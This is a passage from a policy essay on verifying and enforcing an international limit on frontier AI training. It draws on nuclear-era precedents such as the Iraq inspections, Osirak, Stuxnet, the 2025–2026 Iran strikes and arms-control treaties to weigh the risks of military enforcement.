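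Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and governments can monitor power use and analyse trade in chips. Tamper-resistant counters that record how much computing a chip has done and cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. NVIDIA's H100 already has security features that can certify what a chip is running, but they don't yet cover work shared among many chips, which frontier training requires.

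*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's network traffic so that rivals could later check it in a way both trust. The design is only schematic, and it covers only clusters that inspectors already know about.

Much of the field has the same emphasis. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling monitored sites than on finding hidden ones. Yet the most dangerous suspicions are likely to concern hidden sites. If the United States thinks China has a secret data centre in the mountains, perfect records from every declared site will not reassure it.

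States could start verification before the technology for it is ready if they accepted more intrusion. Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors on site, or keeping chips switched off where nobody could verify their use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think verification is likely feasible even if states need it very soon, provided there is substantial political will and the inspected countries participate to some extent.

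Muhammad Amir is more sceptical in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*: "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." That is a fair point about models, but most of these limits apply to chips, which inspectors can count. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and leaving cheaters worse off. This is probably the most that states can expect. They would still have some doubts about each other, and a frightened government might act on them.

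### When proof of compliance exposes a state to attack

A state may also refuse inspections even though it is keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms are hard to limit mainly because the monitoring needed to prove compliance may also help the other side attack.

In one model of arms control, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would be better off using what it learns to attack. Suppose inspectors have to catch 70% of violations to deter cheating, but any inspections that catch more than 50% would expose the inspected state's defences. The two states then can't make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

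Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring had no military value, some deal would always be possible, even when cheating would bring a fast and decisive advantage. The monitored state could accept more monitoring until the other was satisfied. Their model leaves out false alarms. They say a modest number wouldn't change the results much, but a higher number would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it kept its promises.

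The conflict between transparency and security is worst when the banned activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, or takes place near other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. AI is an extreme case, since the same chips can run a hospital's software one day and be used for a forbidden training run the next.

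How much an inspection would expose depends on the data centre. Satellites already show where the biggest commercial ones are, so inspecting them would add little to a rival's list of targets. But an inspector might see trade secrets, or learn how the cooling and backup power work, which would help a saboteur. Inspecting a military or intelligence site would reveal far more. For this reason, the MIRI draft allows less invasive monitoring at sensitive sites, but a government could use those sites to cheat.

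Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could tell the other side only whether a state was complying. The technical body in the MIRI draft can't do this, because it must give the United States and China everything it receives, including declarations and monitoring data. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but even that could help an attacker. The United States and China would each be giving it to the country most able to attack their data centres, and a smaller country would be giving it to both. A device that reported only whether a training run stayed under the cap would reveal much less, so better verification technology could make inspections safer as well as more accurate.

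### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over banned weapons that Iraq no longer had, after years of disputes about inspections. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. The Council created a body called UNSCOM to inspect Iraq alongside the IAEA. Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, because it had come close to building a nuclear weapon and had hidden much of the work. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons with no inspectors present and few records, so it couldn't later prove that they were gone.

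In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released a large store of documents that revealed how much it had concealed, especially about biological weapons. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He was right, but Iraq's lies had left it with little credibility. According to the postwar investigation cited by Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

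Iraq nevertheless kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also handled his personal safety. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that he was protecting himself.

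In October 1998, Congress passed a law supporting efforts to remove Saddam, and Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM. Iraq let the inspectors resume work in November under threat of attack, but in December UNSCOM reported that Iraq still wasn't cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included Saddam's security services as well as suspected weapons sites, which must have strengthened his suspicion about the purpose of the inspections. The inspectors did not return for almost four years, so the bombing, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for enforcement, left other governments knowing less about Iraq's weapons.

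In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One source was an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted he had made up a story about mobile biological laboratories. But according to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption. They knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

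Inspectors returned in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits. They found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, but they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

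The new inspections were a second check, and they found almost nothing, but they did not prevent the war. The earlier example helps explain why. With its error rates, a clean result from the second check exactly cancels a flag from the first, so a government would end up thinking a violation was as likely as it did before either check, whether that was 2% or 90%.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that if inspections hadn't threatened Saddam, he would have accepted them and the war would not have happened. This is less certain, because Saddam may have expected little reward for proving his innocence. Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, had said in 1997 that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq complied on weapons, and the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting him gone.

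Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman say no evidence supports this, but after his capture Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. Under either explanation, proving compliance would have required openness that helped one of his enemies.

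The case is most relevant to a coalition enforcing a limit against a weak state. Iraq had lost a war, accepted inspections under duress and had no nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from it about whether the United States would attack China on similar evidence. But similar mistakes could happen under an AI limit. A country that had scrapped thousands of chips without witnesses might be unable to account for them, just as Iraq could not account for its weapons. A government that knew the coalition wanted to overthrow it would have good reason to keep inspectors out of its most sensitive data centres, even if it was training nothing there. Blix did not get the months he asked for, although few people thought Iraq was months away from a bomb. If a government thought a rival might have ASI within weeks, it would probably give inspectors even less time.

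## What attacks on nuclear programmes led to

No state has bombed a data centre to enforce a limit on AI. Iran has attacked data centres during its current war with the United States and Israel, but for other reasons. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have bombed, sabotaged and threatened since the 1940s because they feared what a rival would do with a finished weapon. Some of these attacks met no military response, but others led to war, including the current one with Iran, which began in February 2026.

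### What makes a state attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that a state was more likely to do either if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the same data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the explanation behind it. The United States and China arguably meet all three conditions, but their only war, in Korea, ended more than seventy years ago.

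An earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), reported that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they thought a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that sufficiently frightened governments would attack regardless of a treaty's terms. But most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, so they could threaten much less retaliation than China could today.

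Fuhrmann's separate survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, and about ten disputes in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. Most of the attacks came during wars already under way. For example, Allied forces repeatedly hit a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s.

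Peacetime attacks are better evidence than wartime ones about enforcing an AI limit, but they are rare. Summarising their research in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two since 1941, both by Israel. They apparently treated the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which punished Iraq for obstructing inspectors, as a continuation of the Gulf War.

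A researcher writing for Lawfare used a wider definition and found 70 attacks since 1942. Assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and drone strikes. Seven of the 70 came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that relying more on preventive force would probably raise the risk of escalation.

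### Whether bombing delays a programme

Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 slowed the target's nuclear programme. The peacetime attacks did, though only modestly. The wartime attacks were less successful because bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where to aim. In 1991, the United States badly damaged some of Iraq's nuclear plants but left others untouched because it didn't know they existed.

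The successful attacks hit similar programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had each concentrated its work at one site and relied on foreign help. A strike could also make suppliers less willing to replace what it had destroyed.

Attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them most when the target was still far from building a bomb, which is also when international law gives such attacks the least support. Similarly, a coalition enforcing limits on AI could do the most damage with the least risk by destroying a data centre before its chips were running, but at that point it would have almost no argument that it faced an imminent attack.

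### China in the 1960s

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to become the world's fifth nuclear power, and President Kennedy feared that a bomb would make its government more aggressive. According to Fuhrmann, his administration considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons on Chinese facilities, among other options. In 1963, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one the next month.

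Five years later, the Soviet Union considered an attack of its own. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. By then China had a small arsenal. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. They also agreed to border talks. The Soviet Union never attacked, and China kept its weapons.

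This case most closely resembles a possible American strike on a Chinese data centre, and both would-be attackers decided not to strike. The threats were still dangerous, because a nuclear-armed government that disperses its leaders and alerts its forces has less time to recognise a false alarm.

Yudkowsky's plan relies on great powers acting together, and the record of such cooperation against nuclear programmes is discouraging. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China's programme in 1963, and the Soviets raised it with the Americans in 1969, but no joint action followed. In the 1970s, after detecting what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. The United States declined, but Western governments pressed South Africa diplomatically, and it abandoned the test. South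 Africa later built six bombs before giving them up.

Great powers could still agree on a strike. The superpowers were rivals, and each found it easier to tolerate a new nuclear state than to trust the other. If the United States and China both thought ASI would kill everyone, they would have a stronger common interest in stopping it. China's rivals also proved able to tolerate its bomb, but nobody could be sure of that in 1964. A government that feared human extinction might not be willing to take a similar risk.

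### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that had not started operating. France had supplied it for peaceful research, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

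Iraq did not strike back at the time. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, notes that Iraq was already fighting Iran and had little capacity for another war. It eventually responded during the 1991 Gulf War by firing Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, but they missed.

After the raid on Osirak, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme, so Iraq lost its route to plutonium. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* cites research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, who concluded that losing Osirak convinced Iraq's leaders that they needed their own deterrent. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's earlier effort had lacked direction, and that the raid led to a secret programme, which Iraq pursued with far more determination. Iraq spread the work across many sites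 and concentrated on enriching uranium instead. It was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots who bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 for making his job easier. He may have been partly right, since nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons and might have started a secret programme anyway. But the raid replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a programme that foreign governments mostly couldn't see.

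The same could happen after a strike on a declared data centre. A government that lost one might divide its remaining chips among smaller, hidden sites and assign more of its best researchers to them. The strike would then have delayed the known project but made the next one harder to find.

### North Korea, 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When the IAEA found irregularities in its nuclear declarations and asked for special inspections, North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. In 1994, it began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and that fuel could have given it plutonium for several bombs. The US defence secretary, William Perry, later said that officials had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

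The Pentagon was planning for a strike, and the United States was pushing for sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. American commanders estimated that a war could cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days. In June, former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and brought back an offer to freeze the programme. That October, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors.

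The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. A strike in 1994 might have delayed that test, but it might also have started a deadly war. North Korea has so far not used its nuclear weapons in an attack.

India made a similar choice over Pakistan in the 1980s. According to Fuhrmann, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. Officials in New Delhi worried about foreign condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks war would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead. Individual governments clearly weighed both retaliation and condemnation in these decisions, although he and Kreps found statistically that, in general, neither deters attackers.

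### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the US Air Force but expected "severe blowback" if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning or a public justification.

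Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018. Syria denied having a reactor and bulldozed the site. Because neither government described what had happened, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, faced less public pressure to respond, and he didn't. Syria did not rebuild the reactor, and Global Security Review credits the raid with setting back the country's nuclear programme and bringing international scrutiny to a site Syria had never declared to the IAEA.

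Al-Kibar is probably the best example of a strike that enforced a limit without a war, but it depended on secrecy, which the publicity rule in MIRI's draft might prevent. An announcement might reassure the target, but it would also make doing nothing humiliating. Assad could also pretend the reactor had never existed, because almost nobody outside his government knew about it. A government would find that much harder with a large commercial data centre.

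### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet therefore probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme only briefly, though analysts disagree about how long the delay was.

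The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear site at Natanz killed nobody, and Iran did not go to war. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks and for one in 2012 that wiped around 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. These may have been retaliation for Stuxnet, but Iran had other quarrels with both countries. Stuxnet also spread from Natanz to computers around the world, so the attackers could no longer control who studied their methods.

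### The Iran deal and its collapse

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons usually need, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted unusually thorough inspections. These terms lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

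The Iran nuclear deal avoided the veto problem that MIRI's proposed council would face. If a party complained that Iran was violating the agreement, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, but couldn't use its veto to block them. A two-member AI council could use a similar rule for economic penalties so that neither the United States nor China could block them, though each would have to trust the other not to abuse the rule.

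Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal when President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%. By 2025, American intelligence thought Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for its first bomb in less than a week, although it did not think Iran had decided to build one.

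The limit on Iran's nuclear programme broke down after the United States, its strongest enforcer, left it while Iran was still complying. If an AI limit relied on assurances as well as threats, a government deciding whether to give up its chips would remember that Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and lost the promised benefits three years later.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations. Iran responded by announcing more advanced centrifuges and a third enrichment site, according to Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan to the agency that day, and that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. The visit never happened because Israel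 began bombing Iran that day. American and Iranian negotiators had also planned to meet on 15 June.

Israel said it was stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. It attacked enrichment plants, but also missile sites, air defences, military commanders and scientists. According to Inkstick, states had usually killed nuclear scientists covertly, but Israel took responsibility for killing several. On 22 June, the United States bombed the underground plant at Fordow and struck Natanz and Isfahan.

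Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It responded more mildly to the United States, giving advance warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel before a ceasefire began on 24 June.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries then exchanged air and missile strikes in 2024, so the 2025 attack fits their theory that past conflict makes such attacks more likely, even though their forecast had played down the risk. They also warned that Iran's programme was too spread out, and had too many experts of its own, for bombing to work as it had in Iraq and Syria.

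*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. According to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on the day the attack began. The agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. If Iran enriched that amount further, it would have enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure.

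Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks. In the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting, they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency doesn't know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a UN Security Council meeting in October to grant access immediately, which he calls its legal obligation. In November, the agency suggested "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

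The United States and its European allies accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors and may well have something to hide. But it also has a plausible fear that their findings will help someone choose the next targets, the same fear that Coe and Vaynman describe in Iraq.

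### The war that began in February 2026

In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September. Iran's currency collapsed, and its security forces killed thousands of people in the protests that followed. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that threats and attacks had made normal safeguards impossible. The agency couldn't confirm that Iran had stopped enriching uranium, though it found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon. Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme, but he later told Congress that Iran had restarted it.

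On 28 February, while negotiations were under way, the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. It was mainly preventive in the terms used here, because neither government had shown that Iran was about to attack.

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states within hours. It also blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, joined the war in March, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran after it struck their territory. In September, the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began an offensive that escalated the country's civil war.

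Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. Lebanon's health ministry has reported 4,386 deaths, and the World Health Organization has reported 2,361 in Yemen. The war has killed 73 people in Israel, and the US military reports 23 American deaths. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and further missiles followed. The strikes killed 156 people, including 120 pupils.

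A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June failed to end the war, and heavy fighting resumed in July. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December talks had stalled and both countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran still claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

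### How much of the war was enforcement

Nuclear enforcement was only one of the reasons for the 2026 war. Trump announced that the attack was meant to change Iran's government, citing the government's support for armed groups, its killing of protesters and the hostage crisis of 1979. He also warned about nuclear weapons and, at other times, spoke of taking Iran's oil. The attack killed Iran's head of state and dozens of officials, which is not a way to enforce a limit on uranium. Even if Iran had never enriched any, Israel and the United States would still have had reasons to want its government gone, especially when protests had made it look weak.

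However, the nuclear dispute was a major cause of the war. It was the main reason for the sanctions and the strikes of June 2025. Those strikes ended most inspections, so by 2026 nobody could verify whether Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American and Israeli leaders could then present the uncertainty as a danger. Over more than twenty years, each round of sabotage, sanctions and bombing had also given both sides more reason to expect another.

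It seems fair to treat the June 2025 attacks on Iran as military enforcement with some wider aims, and the 2026 war as a broader conflict that earlier enforcement made more likely, though it is impossible to say by how much. An AI coalition might have narrower aims than Trump's, and MIRI's draft forbids using enforcement as a pretext for regime change. But aims can widen once a war seems winnable, and a target that has seen what happened to Iran may not believe a promise to keep them narrow.

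Judgments of a strike also change over time. In July 2025, the attack on Iran appeared to have been a twelve-day war that wrecked three enrichment plants. By December 2026, the uranium was still missing and the region was at war. Views of the 1981 strike on Osirak had also changed by 1991.

### How far the record can be trusted

The peacetime attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 led to no military response at the time, while those on Iran in 2025 and 2026 led to war. The share of these attacks that led to war, one half, is a poor estimate of *e*, the chance that an enforcement crisis becomes a war, because there are only four attacks, the last two are closely connected, and many crises over nuclear programmes never reached an attack.

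The attacks that took place were also probably less risky than the ones governments decided against. Israel attacked Iraq while Iraq was fighting Iran, and attacked Syria when Syria was too weak to want a war. The United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because it expected the consequences to be too severe.

The share of past attacks that led to war can understate the risk of future ones if governments attacked only where the risk was low. Suppose there are ten suspected programmes, and attacking any of the first five carries a 10% chance of war, while attacking any of the others carries a 60% chance. If governments attack only the first five, about one attack in ten will lead to war. A coalition that used that figure to plan attacks on all ten would face an average risk of 35% per attack, and 60% in the cases that worried it most.

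Almost all the attacks targeted states without nuclear weapons. The exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's failed attempt to hit Dimona in 1991, when Israel had an undeclared arsenal and Iraq was already at war. No state has successfully attacked a nuclear-armed rival's nuclear programme to disable it. This may be because nuclear weapons reliably deter such attacks, in which case an American strike on a Chinese data centre is very unlikely. But the attacks provide almost no evidence about what would happen if such a strike took place.

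The record is more useful for judging the risk of attacking weaker states outside an agreement. It suggests that a single strike on an isolated government can happen without starting a war, particularly if the attacker keeps quiet about it. It also suggests that repeated attacks on a country with missiles, allies and control of a vital shipping route can cause a regional war.

### How data centres differ from nuclear plants

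A state could probably rebuild an AI project faster than a reactor or an enrichment plant. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 chips in an existing factory building in Memphis in about four months. The chips would be harder to replace. A coalition that controlled their sale could prolong the delay by refusing to supply more, much as France did with Iraq. Such a refusal would work less well against China, which makes some of its own chips.

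Iran could move its uranium before the bombs fell but couldn't duplicate it, whereas the owner of a trained AI model can keep copies of the file in several countries. Bombing a data centre would interrupt a training run and destroy the chips, but it might leave a dangerous model intact if one already existed. The attackers would have to act before training finished, or before the owner made a copy, which adds to the pressure to strike early and on weaker evidence.

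Attacking a data centre is riskier if civilians rely on it. Osirak was technically a civilian reactor, but no hospital or bank depended on it. A large commercial data centre may serve thousands of organisations, some of them in the attacker's own country. It has few staff and contains nothing radioactive, so the bombing itself might kill few people, but the loss of services could harm many more. Customers would also notice immediately, which rules out the silence that helped Israel and Syria avoid a war.

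Governments also usually had years to argue about what to do about another country's nuclear programme. The United States debated attacking China's programme for much of the early 1960s, and Iran's enrichment work became public more than twenty years before Israel bombed it. In 1994, Carter had time to fly to Pyongyang and return with an offer while the Pentagon was still preparing its options. A president who expected a training run to produce ASI in three weeks might decide there was no time for such a visit.

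## What arms-control treaties between rivals show

The states that bombed nuclear sites mostly attacked much weaker countries, but an AI limit would have to bind the United States and China. The closest precedents are treaties in which rival powers limited their own weapons. Rivals have cheated on many of these treaties, but no great power has gone to war with another mainly because it caught the other cheating. However, the failure to enforce the Treaty of Versailles helped bring on the Second World War.

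### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling them to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could be used to make a bomb. A state that broke the rules would face "condign punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would scrap its own bombs only after the controls were working.

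Most of the plan came from a report that a panel chaired by David Lilienthal had written for the State Department that spring. The panel didn't think inspectors alone could catch cheating. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and nobody would have to judge what it was for. MIRI's draft relies on similar reasoning when it presumes that a training run above the cap is aimed at superintelligence. The panel also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and would have time to respond. This was an early attempt to make breakout times long and roughly equal.

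Baruch added the punishment and the ban on vetoing it. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report at the State Department, thought these would add nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. Punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls, and to keep the veto. Soviet leaders expected states friendly to Washington to dominate the authority. Its inspectors would also learn where Soviet industry was, which would help American bombers in a war. The Soviet Union would have to give up its own project while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would know how to make more even after scrapping them. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission approved the plan in December, and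 the plan then failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The ban on vetoes may not have prevented an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and many historians doubt that any plan would have stopped him. But a country that is behind in AI could object to a limit on the same grounds as the Soviet Union did, especially if it had to open its data centres before the leading country gave anything up.

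### Seven treaties and how states broke them

Later treaties were less ambitious than the Baruch Plan, and none gave an international body the power to punish a great power.

| Treaty | Limit | Check | Violation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | A German army of 100,000, with no tanks, warplanes or submarines | Allied inspectors until 1927 | Secret rearmament, then open rearmament from 1935 | Brief occupation of several towns in 1920; protests by 1935 |
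| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | Exchange of data on new ships | Cruisers over the weight limit | Very little; Japan left lawfully at the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No new nuclear-armed states | IAEA inspections | Secret work in Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria | Sanctions, talks, and attacks by individual states |
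| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | Protests until the Soviet Union dismantled it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | None | A huge secret Soviet programme | Mostly private diplomacy |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001, and satellites | A Russian cruise missile | Protests, sanctions on Russian firms, American withdrawal in 2019 |
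| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year | Russia refused inspections and suspended the treaty | The United States withheld its own data |

### Germany and Japan between the wars

The Treaty of Versailles is the best historical argument for strict enforcement. Allied inspectors destroyed many German weapons, but Germany trained pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union. In 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. France had the stronger army but would not act without Britain, and its generals overestimated the German force. If the Allies had driven those troops out, they might have avoided a far worse war three years later, though historians disagree about whether Hitler would have lost power or waited.

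The Allies had been willing to use force earlier. In April 1920, German troops entered the demilitarised zone to put down an uprising, and France occupied Frankfurt and several nearby towns until the German troops left. Britain objected. In 1923, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. More than a hundred Germans died, the German currency collapsed, and France ended up isolated and short of money. By 1936, French leaders had learned that enforcing the treaty without Britain was expensive. A coalition enforcing an AI limit could likewise be worn down by years of disputes over smaller violations before it faced its most dangerous violator.

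Versailles was also a treaty that winners imposed on a loser. Resentment of it helped Hitler gain power, so its terms, as well as its weak enforcement, may have contributed to the Second World War. It is most relevant to a limit that great powers force on an unwilling country.

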